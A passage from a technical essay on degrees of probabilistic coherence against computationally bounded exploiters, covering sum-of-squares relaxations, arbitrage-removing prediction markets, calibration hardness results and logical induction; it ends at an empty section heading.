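Researchers in prediction markets and machine learning call the polytope of coherent prices the marginal polytope. The k-locally coherent prices form a larger polytope around it, called a relaxation, which keeps only the linear constraints on at most k claims. In 1990, Hanif Sherali and Warren Adams introduced a series of relaxations for optimisation problems with yes-or-no variables. Level k assigns a probability to each of the 2ᵏ patterns of values in every group of k variables, and the probabilities for any two groups must match on the variables they share. The highest level, with all n variables in one group, is exact.

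For the three voters, level 2 accepts the impossible prices, which put a price of 1 on every claim that two voters differ. Each pair of voters gets probability 1/2 for yes and no, and 1/2 for no and yes. Each voter then says yes with probability 1/2 in every pair, so the distributions for the pairs are consistent with each other. Level 3 rejects these prices because it requires one distribution over all three votes. It also rejects the ring of 101, since it must assign probabilities to every triangle that includes Ann. Yet the 101 original prices, taken alone, are k-locally coherent even for k = 100. Limiting groups to k claims is therefore quite different from limiting them to k variables.

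*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), a preprint, links these relaxations to exploiters with limited sets of bets. Each exploiter may combine at most k claims, and only in groups that fit known rules of inference, such as a claim and its negation. Dragonevskiy describes the mathematics as standard and presents only two things as new: the correspondence between exploiters and relaxations, and its consequence that a limited reasoner can be coherent only by degrees.

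A forecaster that repairs only the small contradictions, by moving to the nearest k-locally coherent list, is still sure to improve its accuracy as measured by the squared penalty, even if larger contradictions remain. The earlier proof that the nearest coherent list has a lower squared penalty in every world relied only on the polytope being convex and containing every possible world, and both are true of these relaxations.

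### Pseudo-distributions as beliefs

A stronger series of relaxations uses sums of squares. Let each variable be 1 or −1, and let the forecaster price every polynomial in these variables up to some degree ℓ. Barak and Steurer (2014), in *Sum-of-Squares Proofs and the Quest toward Optimal Algorithms*, define a degree-ℓ pseudo-distribution by three conditions on such prices:

- Prices add up and scale in the same way as averages.
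- The constant 1 has price 1.
- The square of any polynomial of degree at most ℓ/2 has a price of at least zero.

The prices must also respect any known equations, such as x² = 1. Requiring the price of a square to be nonnegative rules out one type of Dutch book. A square is never negative, so a forecaster who priced one below zero would be paying an exploiter to take something that could never cost the exploiter money.

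Prices from any real probability distribution meet these conditions, but so do some prices that fit no distribution. *Disordered Systems Insights on Computational Hardness* (2022) describes a charlatan who claims to know a distribution over three numbers x, y and z, each 1 or −1, that always add up to zero, which is impossible. At degree 2, the charlatan can still quote 0 for each number and −1/2 for the product of any two different numbers. The price of (x + y + z)² is then 3 − 3 = 0, as it should be, and no square has a negative price.

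The contradiction appears at degree 4. If x + y + z = 0, then (x + y)² = z², so 2 + 2xy = 1 and xy is always −1/2. The price of (xy)² must therefore be 1/4. But x² and y² are both 1, so that price must also be 1.

With 1 for yes and −1 for no, the charlatan's degree-2 prices give each pair of voters a probability of 3/4 of differing. The three claims that a pair differs cost 2.25 together, but at most two can be true, so the test doesn't detect a sure profit of 0.25. It does rule out pricing all three claims at 1, because each product would then have price −1 and (x + y + z)² would have price 3 − 6 = −3, although a square can't be negative.

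Barak and Steurer explain that, under a mild condition, either a degree-ℓ pseudo-distribution satisfies a given set of equations or a degree-ℓ proof shows that the equations have no solution. Finding one or the other takes time n^O(ℓ), which is polynomial for fixed ℓ. For n variables that are each 1 or −1, the method is exact by degree 2n, but at that degree the computation is about as large as listing every world.

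*Sum of Squares* (2014) asks what it could mean to give a variable probability 0.6 when a formula already determines its value. One answer comes from a puzzle about a hidden clique. In a random graph on n points, each pair is joined with probability 1/2, then ω points are chosen in secret and all joined to one another to form the clique. With enough computation, an observer can almost always identify the clique from the graph alone. An observer with less computation might start by giving each point probability ω/n of being in the clique, then raise the probability for points with many links.

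In *Proofs, beliefs and algorithms through the lens of Sum of Squares* (2016), Barak and Steurer interpret pseudo-distributions as the beliefs of such an observer. As the degree rises, the beliefs must be consistent with stronger proofs. They become less uncertain and eventually settle on the true clique, although the observer has learned nothing new about the graph. *A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem* (Barak, Hopkins and colleagues, 2016) adds that these beliefs reflect only what one restricted proof system can establish, which may be less than a limited observer could infer.

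That system covers a lot of ordinary reasoning about probability. *Polynomial-time probabilistic reasoning with partial observations via implicit learning in probability logics* (2018) notes that several of the main probability inequalities, including Cauchy–Schwarz, have low-degree proofs. A pseudo-distribution of sufficient degree therefore satisfies these inequalities even if no real distribution fits it.

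### Removing arbitrage from prediction markets

Some prediction markets already use relaxations to set prices. A combinatorial market sells tickets on many related claims, and an automated market maker acts as the forecaster by quoting a price for each. During the 2011–12 Republican primaries, Intrade treated its claims as unrelated, so "Romney sweeps the first five primaries, including Iowa" could cost more than "Romney wins Iowa". Exact pricing would prevent this but is usually impractical. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues found in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* that exact pricing is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, even if traders can bet only on very limited types of claim.

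Dudík and colleagues designed a market maker that prices small groups of claims separately, then looks for constraints that the prices violate. When it finds one, it trades the corresponding Dutch book against its own prices. This moves the prices towards coherence and reduces the market maker's worst-case loss.

For example, suppose the Democrats have a 0.4 chance of winning each of three states, and their chances of winning both states in a pair are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The chance that they win at least one state is at least the sum of the single chances minus the sum of the pair chances, or 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. It is at most 1.2 minus the chances of any two pairs, and subtracting the two larger ones gives 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. If a ticket on "at least one" costs 0.65, the market maker buys it, buys tickets on the three pairs and sells tickets on the three single states. It collects 0.05 overall, and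 the tickets it holds always pay at least as much as the tickets it sold.

Claims about many states can have exponentially many constraints like the lower bound. The program searches for one that the current prices violate badly and adds only that one, a technique called constraint generation. It can find the best upper bound of this type quickly, but for long lists of states it uses an approximate search for the lower bound. It can therefore catch some books with many claims without checking every group of that size, although it may miss others.

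Dudík and colleagues tested the design on more than 300,000 probability estimates that 16,000 people gave before the 2008 US presidential election, treating each estimate as a trader with a fixed budget. Exact pricing was possible with ten states but not with more than 20. With ten states, the new market maker was clearly more accurate than separate markets, except at very small budgets. It was also competitive with exact pricing on the logarithmic penalty and did best of the three on the squared penalty.

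*A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections*, by Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues, describes a live election market that used the design in 2012. The market had 437 active traders, 17,222 kinds of ticket and 20,983 constraints. All but 261 of the constraints were in place as soon as the program created the claims they applied to. One constraint involved the claims that Republicans would win a chain of neighbouring states from Mexico to Canada and that Democrats would win one from the Atlantic to the Pacific. The chains would have to cross, so the two prices cannot add up to more than 1. Anyone with a map can see this, but a program would probably miss it unless someone had supplied the rule, so even a book of two claims may take some insight to find.

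Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016), in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, combined this fast, partial method with a slower one that can remove all remaining arbitrage. The slow method keeps a short list of possible worlds, looks for a mixture of them close to the current prices, and uses an optimisation program to choose which world to add next. Choosing each world is NP-hard in the worst case, but the market maker can interrupt the search without risking a loss. They tested the method on 88,000 trades from a basketball tournament with 2⁶³ possible outcomes. Once the slow method ran fast enough to be practical, it gave more accurate forecasts than the partial method alone. Kroer and colleagues also want to remove arbitrage because it rewards traders who bring only computing power, and they think a market should attract traders who bring information.

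### Beliefs that are impossible as a whole

The main objection to any limit on group size is that prices can pass every check up to the limit and still be incoherent as a whole. This can happen when different parts of a system set the prices. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) considers AI agents built from several components that each give coherent prices for their own claims. An exploiter cannot make a Dutch book against any one component, but may be able to guarantee a profit by trading with several at once.

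Hidden cliques are a more extreme case. In a purely random graph of n points, the largest clique has about 2 log₂ n members, which is at most about 40 for a million points. Barak and colleagues prove that, for any fixed degree and large enough n, there is almost always a pseudo-distribution that describes a clique of nearly √n members in such a graph. At that degree, the forecaster can hold detailed, mutually consistent beliefs about the members of a clique that doesn't exist.

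This may be an acceptable mistake for a limited forecaster. The best known efficient methods can find a hidden clique only if its size is at least some fixed fraction of √n. If no efficient method can tell a random graph from one with a smaller hidden clique, then none can show that the forecaster is wrong.

This defence fails for random 3XOR, another problem that Barak and colleagues discuss. Take n yes-or-no quantities and many random claims, each of the form "an odd number of these three quantities are true" or "an even number are". With enough claims, no assignment of truth values makes much more than half the claims true. Dima Grigoriev still constructed pseudo-distributions under which every claim is certain, even at degrees proportional to n. Selling such a forecaster one ticket on each claim for $1 would earn nearly 50 cents per ticket in every world, so large books don't always pay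 as little as they do in the ring.

Part of this profit is also easy to find. The claims are simultaneous equations about odd and even numbers, and eliminating one unknown at a time quickly produces a set of claims that cannot all be true. An exploiter who sells one ticket on each claim in that set is sure to make at least one euro. A logical inductor couldn't keep quoting such prices in one problem after another, because an efficient trader could use elimination to win a euro each time.

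## How much more computation a forecaster needs than its exploiters

A forecaster could avoid losing money on 3XOR claims by running the elimination itself before quoting any prices, which takes no more computation than the exploiter uses. Defending against other exploiters takes much more computation. The proposals for a weaker standard differ first in how much computation the forecaster needs. A standard that counts only efficient exploiters is of little use to an efficient forecaster if meeting it takes far more than efficient computation.

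### One event or many

Defensive forecasting takes little computation when the forecaster prices one yes-or-no event at a time. The forecaster finds each price by repeatedly halving an interval of possible prices, and it runs the bettor's rule once per halving. A precision of one millionth takes about twenty halvings, so the forecaster needs only about twenty times as much computation as the bettor, whatever rule the bettor uses. Defending against a mixture of bettors takes about twenty times as much computation as running all of them. The calibration rule of Vovk and colleagues sums over all past rounds, so with ten halvings a round it calculates about 500 million terms in 10,000 rounds, which an ordinary computer can do easily.

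The task is harder when an event has many possible outcomes. If probabilities must be multiples of 0.1, there are 11 possible forecasts for a yes-or-no event, 92,378 for ten outcomes and about 20 million for twenty. Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, show that this growth is probably a real obstacle. They study weak calibration, which uses continuous tests. Each test gives most weight to forecasts near one grid point, and the weight changes gradually as the forecast moves.

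Hazan and Kakade's proof turns a calibrated forecaster into a method for finding a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. The forecaster repeatedly predicts what two players will do, and each player chooses a nearly best response to the prediction about the other. For example, in one game Ann and Bob each show one side of a coin, and Ann wins if the sides match while Bob wins if they differ. If the forecaster keeps predicting that Ann will mostly show heads, Bob shows tails. A calibrated forecaster must then predict tails for Bob, so Ann shows tails too, and the prediction about her is wrong. Only predictions near 50% for both players can last. Hazan and Kakade prove that for any such game, if the forecaster is well calibrated, the players' responses to a randomly chosen past forecast are probably close to an equilibrium.

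The problems that reduce to finding such equilibria form a class called PPAD. Each has a solution, but researchers widely believe that no randomized polynomial-time method can find it in general. If they are right, no algorithm can achieve weak calibration at every precision ε in total time polynomial in the number of outcomes d and in 1/ε. This does not rule out the method for yes-or-no events. The proof also needs a precision finer than 1/d^(3/2), or one thousandth for 100 outcomes, so it does not show that rough calibration requires a lot of computation.

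Pricing many claims at once is hard even at a fixed precision. *Logical Induction* and the many-claim version of defensive forecasting both search for a fixed point, a list of prices that some continuous function leaves unchanged. *Computational Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Large Games* (2014) proves that finding a fixed point to within some constant margin of error is PPAD-hard, even for functions that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time and that change at a limited rate.

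This carries over to bets. Let f be such a function, turning any list p of n prices between 0 and 1 into another such list f(p), and let a bettor stake f(p) − p. Suppose the forecaster finds prices at which this bettor can gain at most δ under any assignment of true and false. If the bettor buys x tickets on a claim, the claim's price is at most 1 − x, so the bettor gains at least x² if the claim is true. If the bettor sells x tickets, the price is at least x, so the bettor gains at least x² if the claim is false. Some assignment makes every bet win, so the squares of the stakes add up to at most δ. Then f changes no price by more than √δ, and the forecaster has found an approximate fixed point. Defending a long list of prices against one efficient bettor in a single round is therefore PPAD-hard in general, although defending one price takes only a few halvings.

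### The running time of logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time for their algorithm. They call the running time "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and tries fractions as prices.

The algorithm spends most of its time enforcing the loss caps and setting prices; running the traders takes relatively little. To enforce the caps, it has to check every plausible world, and if the traders have bet on 30 unrelated sentences, there are over a billion worlds. To set prices, it searches through lists of fractions, and 30 sentences priced in hundredths have about 10⁶⁰ possible lists.

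A better program could shorten both searches, but probably could not make them efficient in general. Checking a loss cap means searching for a world in which the trader loses more than the cap. This is NP-complete, like the search for a world in which a proposed Dutch book fails. The other search, for prices, is the fixed-point problem just described.

Some extra computation is unavoidable, because no forecaster that computes its prices in polynomial time can be a logical inductor. For any such forecaster, there is a program that, on input n, computes the forecaster's price on day n for the claim "this program prints 1 on input n". The program prints 1 if that price is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Since the prices take only polynomial time to compute, a trader can run this program on day n and learn the answer before placing its order. It buys a ticket when the answer is 1 and sells one when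 the answer is 0, earning at least 50 cents either way. If it waits for each bet to be settled before making another, its profits grow without limit while its losses stay bounded.

The ban on discontinuous orders doesn't help here, because the trader calculates the price itself and its order need not depend on the published price. A logical inductor must therefore take more than polynomial time, although the argument doesn't show how much more.

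The agents of Oesterheld and colleagues avoid most of this computation because their auctions do not require finding a fixed point or checking possible worlds. However, their guarantee is weaker, since it does not require the agents' estimates to be coherent.

### Tests that can question the predictor

The explicit bounds on predictor size for outcome indistinguishability depend heavily on what information the tests can use. If the tests have size s and use only the case, its outcome and the prediction for it, a predictor of size O(s/ε²) can pass them. If each test can also query the predictions in q other cases, Dwork and colleagues prove a bound of s·q^O(1/ε²).

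Both bounds come from correcting a predictor until it passes the tests. Each correction adds a test to the predictor's circuit. If the test uses only the prediction for the current patient, the circuit has already computed it, so the correction just adds to the circuit's size. But if the test uses predictions for q other patients, the new circuit needs q more copies of the old one, which multiplies its size. For q = 2, and ignoring constants, the two factors compare as follows.

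| Margin ε | 1/ε² | 2^(1/ε²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 0.2 | 25 | about 34 million |
| 0.1 | 100 | about 10³⁰ |

The last column is only a rough guide, because a small change to a constant in the exponent can change the result greatly. By the earlier count, a margin of 0.1 requires at most 33 corrections. If each correction doubled the predictor's size, the predictor would grow by a factor of about nine billion, which is far less than 10³⁰ but still too much for most uses.

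When the tests can read the predictor's code, they are allowed more time on longer programs. If a test can take as many steps as the square of the program's length, adding the test to the program roughly squares that length, and 33 such corrections raise the original length to a power of about nine billion. The general bound is d^(2^O(1/ε²)), where d is the number of bits that describe a case. This is doubly exponential in 1/ε² but doesn't depend on how complicated the real outcomes are.

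Dwork and colleagues also prove that some of this growth is unavoidable if counting cliques is hard. A k-clique is a group of k points in a graph that are all joined to one another. Counting them by checking every group of k points in a graph with d points takes about dᵏ steps. Suppose every counting method needs about d^(αk) steps, for some constant α above zero. Then there is an easily sampled source of outcomes, and a set of tests that each take about d³ steps and make about d queries, such that a predictor needs nearly d^(αk) steps to pass them all within ε = 1/(100k).

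The proof arranges the cases in levels of increasing difficulty. A test can check the easiest cases by itself, and it checks cases at the next level by combining the predictor's answers to easier ones. In clique counting, every 5-clique that contains a given point consists of that point and a 4-clique among its neighbours. Adding up the number of 4-cliques among each point's neighbours therefore counts every 5-clique five times. A test can check the predictor's answer about 5-cliques by adding up d answers about 4-cliques, one for each point, and dividing by five. To pass, a predictor that is right about 4-cliques must also be right about 5-cliques, and so on up to k, although no test counts k-cliques itself. The predictor may still be wrong in a few cases, so the tests also use a method that recovers the right answer from a predictor that is right about most random inputs.

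These tests detect incoherence because the counts for the neighbourhoods logically determine the count for the whole graph, so right answers at one level contradict a wrong answer at the next. The exploiter can find the contradiction with about d questions because the forecaster has done the hard calculations for it.

The computation needed to pass such tests therefore cannot be a fixed polynomial in their size and 1/ε. For any fixed ε, however, the upper bound is polynomial in d if the tests are. The lower bound also applies only to small margins. The obvious method takes about dᵏ steps, so α is at most 1. This means the predictor needs more time than the tests only if k is above 3, which puts ε below 1/300. So the result doesn't show that a predictor must grow a billionfold, or even tenfold, at a margin of 0.1.

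A second lower bound uses a milder assumption, that randomized polynomial-time methods cannot solve every problem in PSPACE. This class contains all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time, including every problem in NP. But the second bound, unlike the first, needs both a margin that shrinks as the cases get longer and a source of outcomes that may take exponential time to sample.

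### Linear-time tests that demand a powerful forecaster

Sandroni proved that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass any announced test that an informed forecaster would pass, but his theorem puts no limit on the ignorant forecaster's computation. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2006) asked how much computation the ignorant forecaster needs.

The first result is that a forecaster needs nearly as much time as the test. Given a forecaster's program, one can build a sequence by picking, at each step, an outcome that the forecaster gives a probability of at most 1/2. After seven outcomes, the forecaster has given the whole sequence a probability of at most 1/128. The test fails a forecaster only if this exact sequence occurs and the forecaster gave it less than 1%. A forecaster that knows the true probabilities fails at most 1% of the time, because it fails only when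 a sequence with a true probability below 1% occurs. But if the source always produces this sequence, the original forecaster always fails. The test has to run the forecaster's program to find the sequence, so it takes more time than the forecaster, but only by a polynomial factor. The trader that beats a polynomial-time logical inductor does a similar computation.

The next test takes only linear time and never runs the forecaster. It reads the outcomes as a number followed by a list of its prime factors. The forecaster fails if the list is right but its forecasts, given the number, assigned that list a probability below ε. It passes otherwise. An informed forecaster again fails at most a fraction ε of the time. An ignorant forecaster must pass on every sequence, including those with the right factors, so its forecasts must give those factors a probability of at least ε. Anyone could then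 factor a number by drawing lists at random from the forecasts and multiplying each list out to check it. With ε at 0.01, about 100 draws would be enough on average.

The third test extends this to every problem in PSPACE by using interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince an efficient verifier that a statement is true. The verifier sends random challenges and checks the replies. The prover has a strategy that always convinces the verifier if the statement is true, but every strategy almost always fails if it is false. Adi Shamir, building on work by Fortnow and others, showed that every PSPACE problem has an interactive proof.

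Fortnow and Vohra's test reads the outcomes as a record of such a conversation. It fails the forecaster only if three things happen together:

1. The record would convince the verifier.
2. The forecaster gave each challenge a probability of at most 1/√q, where q is the number of possible challenges.
3. The forecaster gave the prover's replies a combined probability of at most 1/n, where n is the length of the statement.

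An informed forecaster rarely fails. In each round, at most m of the q challenges are bad, meaning they could let a false proof through. If each bad challenge has a probability of at most 1/√q, the chance of meeting one over r rounds is at most mr/√q. When m and r are 100 and q is 2¹⁰⁰, this is less than one in 100 billion. If all the challenges are good, only one sequence of replies can convince the verifier. The chance that the true probabilities give this sequence at most 1/n and it then occurs is at most 1/n.

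Now suppose the source picks a true statement, draws the challenges at random and gives a successful prover's replies. The first condition holds and the second almost always does, so a forecaster that passes must give those replies a probability above 1/n. Anyone can then use the forecaster as a prover by drawing replies from its forecasts, which convinces the verifier with a probability of about 1/n. About n attempts are enough for a true statement, and the same number would rarely succeed for a false one, so the forecaster's program can be used to solve PSPACE problems.

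Fortnow and Vohra acknowledge that these proofs allow the source of outcomes to be very complicated, since a source that gives a successful prover's replies may need enormous computing power. But the factoring test also works with a simple source that picks two large primes at random, reveals their product, and then reveals the primes. A forecaster that passes against this source could break many current codes. Fortnow and Vohra conclude that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to testing practical forecasting methods.

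Passing the factoring test is harder than avoiding losses to efficient bettors. A test that waits for the whole record can check a factorization by multiplying, whereas a bettor has to stake money before each digit appears. If no efficient method can predict the early digits of a factor, a forecaster that quotes 0.5 for each of them will fail the test but lose nothing on average to an efficient bettor. The result is therefore a bigger problem for a forecaster that must pass every efficient test on long records than for one that only needs to avoid losing money.

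In 2013, Kai-Min Chung, Edward Lui and Rafael Pass used methods from cryptography to reach a more favourable answer. They proved that if the source runs in polynomial time, an uninformed polynomial-time forecaster can pass any polynomial-time test that an informed forecaster would pass. Unless factoring is easy, this result cannot cover a source that picks two primes in secret and reveals them later. The favourable answer therefore depends on the source's probabilities being easy to compute from the visible record, as well as on its outcomes being easy to generate.

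### Predictors that fool larger tests

Predictors can sometimes pass tests much larger than themselves. Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, call such a predictor a supersimulator. They consider randomly drawn n-bit cases with any fixed pattern of yes-or-no outcomes. For every power k and margin ε, they show that there is a size s, at most n^(k^O(1/ε²)), such that some predictor of size at most s passes every test of size up to sᵏ.

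*Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) gives a short proof that again corrects a predictor until it passes. The only change is that the allowed tests grow with the predictor. Each correction still lowers the squared error by at least the same fixed amount, so there are again at most 1/(3ε²) corrections. After the last one, the predictor passes every test allowed at its current size, including tests far larger than itself.

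Earlier work seemed to rule this out, but Dwork and Tankala avoid the problem by choosing the predictor's size after the pattern of outcomes. In 2009 Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan showed that for any given size, there is a pattern of outcomes on which every predictor of that size fails a test only moderately larger than the predictor. In their examples, someone chooses the pattern after the predictor's size, and a somewhat larger circuit can compute the pattern exactly. If all predictors of size 1,000 fail on a pattern, for example, a somewhat larger predictor can still compute it.

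In Dwork and Tankala's example, with k = 100 and ε = 0.1, the upper limit on the predictor's size is n to the power 10³⁰⁰, which is polynomial in n but far too large for anyone to build. If the predictor only has to pass tests twice its own size, the limit is lower but can still be very large. Each correction can triple the predictor's size, so 33 corrections could multiply it by more than 10¹⁵. At a margin of 0.25, there are at most five corrections, and the factor falls to about 243.

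The theorem also doesn't help anyone find the predictor. At each step, someone has to search for a test that the current predictor fails, and this search can be as hard as it was for smaller tests.

Supersimulators are consistent with the lower bound from clique counting because the power of n in the upper bound grows as the margin shrinks. The lower bound applies to supersimulators because a test several times larger than the predictor can contain copies of it, and so can compute its outputs on other cases without querying it. A supersimulator therefore also passes tests that make a limited number of queries. Dwork and Tankala point out that supersimulators were already implicit in the 2020 construction for tests that have access to the predictor's code.

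"Degrees of Incoherence and Coherence Against Computationally Bounded Exploiters" also mentions a related 2024 result about neural networks. A network trained to the lowest possible squared error for its size is multicalibrated, except at a limited number of sizes. The reason is similar. At each of these sizes, a somewhat larger network would be substantially more accurate, and the error can only fall substantially a limited number of times. This makes it plausible that a forecaster could often meet a demanding standard with far less computation than the worst-case bound, although the result assumes that training finds the best network of its size.

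### Who moves last

The order in which the parties commit explains much of the difference between these results. In defensive forecasting, the bettor announces its rule first and the forecaster chooses its forecast in response. With supersimulators, the outcomes come first, then the predictor, and then the tests, which can depend on the predictor but cannot change the outcomes. Fortnow and Vohra's first test reverses this order, since the forecaster's program is already known when the source produces outcomes chosen to make it fail.

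Seeing the other side's program helps a party only if it has enough time to run it. If a bettor and a forecaster each began by simulating the other, neither simulation would finish. The party with more computing time can finish its simulation in slightly more than the other's time limit and then respond to the other's move. In logical induction, the forecaster is the party that responds, so it must run for longer than any of its traders.

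Randomness protects a forecaster from a source that reacts to its exact forecasts, as in Oakes' example, but it does not make up for a lack of computing power. Fortnow and Vohra extend their results to randomized forecasters by choosing, at each step, the outcome to which the forecaster is most likely to assign a probability below 1/2.

An exploiter with secret information can beat a forecaster that has more computing power. For example, someone can multiply two secret primes, publish the product, and bet on the digits of the factors. If the forecaster quotes 0.5 for each digit, this exploiter wins every bet, even with a slower computer. Logical induction's guarantee covers only traders that are fixed programs without private information, so it doesn't protect against a trader who receives new secret primes every day.

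A forecaster can also reduce the computation it needs by revealing only one prediction per case, because it then faces the weaker tests and needs only O(s/ε²) computation. But this secrecy hides contradictions that an auditor might want to find, so the resulting guarantee may be too weak for the people who rely on the forecasts.

Either of two results would settle whether a forecaster of logical claims needs only moderately more computation than its exploiters. The first is an algorithm that, for any fixed power c, resists all traders that take at most nᶜ steps on day n, runs in time polynomial in nᶜ and has a useful limit on its losses. This would show that moderately more is enough. The second is a proof that any such algorithm could solve PPAD-hard or NP-complete problems, which would show the opposite under the usual assumptions. The hardness of finding fixed points doesn't prove this,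 because a forecaster might limit its losses over many days without finding a fixed point each day to set its prices.

For predictions about a population, the question is open at margins like 0.1 or 0.01, where the upper bounds are enormous and the clique-counting bound gives little or no information. A lower bound at those margins would be most informative if it held for ordinary records, such as loans or weather, instead of a source built from clique counts. A method whose computation grew only as a fixed power of q/ε on such records would show that, in practice, a forecaster can have enough computation to let its exploiters ask questions.

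## Whether the coherence needed rises when both sides gain computation

Faster computers help both forecasters and exploiters. If both become a thousand times as fast, whether the forecaster needs more coherent prices depends on what "needs" means.

In the absolute sense, the coherence a forecaster needs is how close its prices must be to a coherent list before nobody can profit from the difference. In the relative sense, a forecaster is coherent enough if no exploiter in a given class, such as polynomial-time programs, can profit from its prices.

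The relative standard can stay the same while the distance from coherence that it allows shrinks. For example, a forecaster that quotes 0.1 for each possible value of a remote digit of π is at a sup-norm distance of 0.9 from coherence. These prices meet the relative standard as long as nobody can compute the digit. Once exploiters can compute it, only prices near 0 and 1 meet the standard, so the distance allowed falls from 0.9 to almost nothing.

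### Stronger exploiters find more Dutch books

An exploiter with more time can repeat its earlier searches and then continue, so it finds all the old Dutch books and perhaps some new ones, such as those on longer rings of voters. Prices that are safe from a fast exploiter are therefore safe from a slow one, but the reverse need not hold. On a fixed list of claims, the absolute standard can only become stricter as exploiters speed up.

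This assumes that the faster exploiter also has the slower one's information and methods. A faster computer could still miss a book that depends on a rule nobody has given it, such as the rule about crossing chains of states in the election market.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, developed a more general version of this idea in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on the website Arbital. The article defines an agent as "efficient" relative to an observer if the agent never makes an error that the observer can systematically predict. This sense of "efficient" is unrelated to polynomial time. For example, a superintelligent agent may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but a person shouldn't expect to predict that the agent's estimate will be 10% too high, because the agent could follow the same reasoning and correct the estimate itself.

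The definition also covers actions. An agent is efficient relative to an observer if its strategy serves its goals at least as well as any strategy the observer can think of. A modern chess program is efficient relative to an ordinary player, who should assume that a strange move is a good one. The same program could still make mistakes that a stronger program would see.

Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* applies this to incoherence. Someone in Berkeley who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco and Berkeley to San Jose might pay $50 for each taxi ride and end up back in Berkeley, $150 poorer. Any process that improves an agent, such as training, redesign or the agent's own reflection, should tend to remove such losses if doing so takes a reasonable amount of computation.

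Perfect coherence would take too much computation, as an example from the same article shows. Suppose someone asks an agent for the probability of a theorem A, and later for the probability of "A and B", where B is a lemma that helps to prove A. Hearing B may help the agent see a proof, so it might answer 0.3 for A and then 0.5 for "A and B". An exploiter who buys a ticket on A for $0.30 and later sells the agent one on "A and B" for $0.50 keeps 20 cents, because the first ticket pays whenever the second does.

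Arbital therefore predicts only that people won't be able to identify any large incoherence of this kind in advance. If they could find it easily, so could the agent, and if it did enough damage to be worth noticing, it would be worth removing. The article allows exceptions, including incoherence that does no damage and powerful agents that haven't been optimized in this way.

This prediction concerns an agent with much more computing power than its observer. If the observer catches up, it may be able to predict incoherence that it couldn't before. Yudkowsky's argument therefore supports the claim that the coherence needed rises in absolute terms, but it doesn't show that an agent can keep meeting that standard when both sides improve.

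### From polynomial to exponential traders

In logical induction, a forecaster can keep up with traders that gain computation. The standard criterion concerns polynomial-time traders, but an exponential logical inductor can be defined in the same way, as one that no exponential-time trader can exploit. Garrabrant proves in *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* that every ordinary logical inductor already contains an exponential one. Its prices on days 2^(2ⁿ) (days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on), paired with the list of proved sentences from the same days, form an exponential logical inductor.

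The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an exponential-time trader exploits the sparse market. We can then build another trader for the original market. On day N, this trader checks whether N equals 2^(2ⁿ) for some n. If so, it runs the exponential-time trader's program for day n and places the same order. Otherwise, it places no order.

The new trader runs in polynomial time. The exponential trader takes at most c × 2^(n^c) steps on day n, for some constant c. Once n is large enough, n^c is less than 2ⁿ, so 2^(n^c) is less than 2^(2ⁿ), which is N, and the simulation takes at most cN steps. For example, when c is 3, this holds from n = 10, because 10³ is 1,000 and 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

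The two traders make the same trades at the same prices. The new trader's worst possible net worth never falls between its trading days, because it keeps its tickets and new proofs can only remove plausible worlds. Its net worth therefore has a lower limit but no upper limit, like the exponential trader's, so it exploits the original market. This is impossible because that market is a logical inductor.

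The days have to be this far apart because, if the sparse market used days 2ⁿ instead, a trader that took 2^(n²) steps on its nth day would need N^(log₂ N) steps on day N = 2ⁿ of the original market, which is more than any polynomial in N.

The theorem supports the view that the relative standard stays the same. A forecaster facing exponential-time traders can keep the old algorithm and run it for much longer before quoting each day's prices.

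The absolute standard still rises for any fixed series of questions. Suppose that on day n the forecaster prices the claim that digit number 2ⁿ of π is a 7. If polynomial-time traders can't predict these digits, an ordinary logical inductor's price tends to 0.1. But exponential-time traders can compute them, so an exponential logical inductor's prices must approach 1 for the sevens and 0 for the rest. The exponential inductor can still price the same claim about digit number 2^(2ⁿ) at 0.1, if exponential-time traders can't predict those digits. So it must remove incoherence that the ordinary inductor could keep, but it may be just as far from coherence on harder questions.

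### What the theorem leaves open

The fifth day of the sparse market is day 4,294,967,296 of the original, and the sixth is about day 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Even if a computer spent only one nanosecond on each day of the original market, which is faster than it could in practice, it would take about four seconds to reach the fifth set of prices and 585 years to reach the sixth.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that any of these six sets of prices is good, because a sparse market, like logical induction, has no deadline by which its prices must become good. The theorem therefore doesn't show how much a forecaster's losses would change over the next year if everyone bought faster computers.

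Proofs also arrive much faster in the sparse market. If on day N the original process lists every theorem with a proof of at most N characters, then on its fifth day the sparse one lists theorems with proofs of over four billion characters. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the case where traders speed up but new proofs keep arriving at the old rate.

The converse of the theorem is false. A price series could use an exponential logical inductor's prices on the sparse days and arbitrary prices on the other days. The full series might never converge, and polynomial-time traders could exploit it on the other days. On the sparse days alone, however, an exponential logical inductor resists polynomial-time traders, because every polynomial-time trader is also an exponential-time trader.

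A logical inductor must run for longer than any of its traders. *Logical predictors cannot dominate their own complexity class* has a similar result for programs that predict a series of bits too complex for them to simulate. No such program can, in general, match every other program with the same time bound, even to within a constant factor. The forecaster must therefore keep its lead as both sides gain computation. If it needs ten times its exploiters' computation, it keeps that lead when both sides grow by the same factor. But if it needs the square of their computation, its own must grow a hundredfold when theirs grows tenfold.

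### How weak traders can create profits for strong ones

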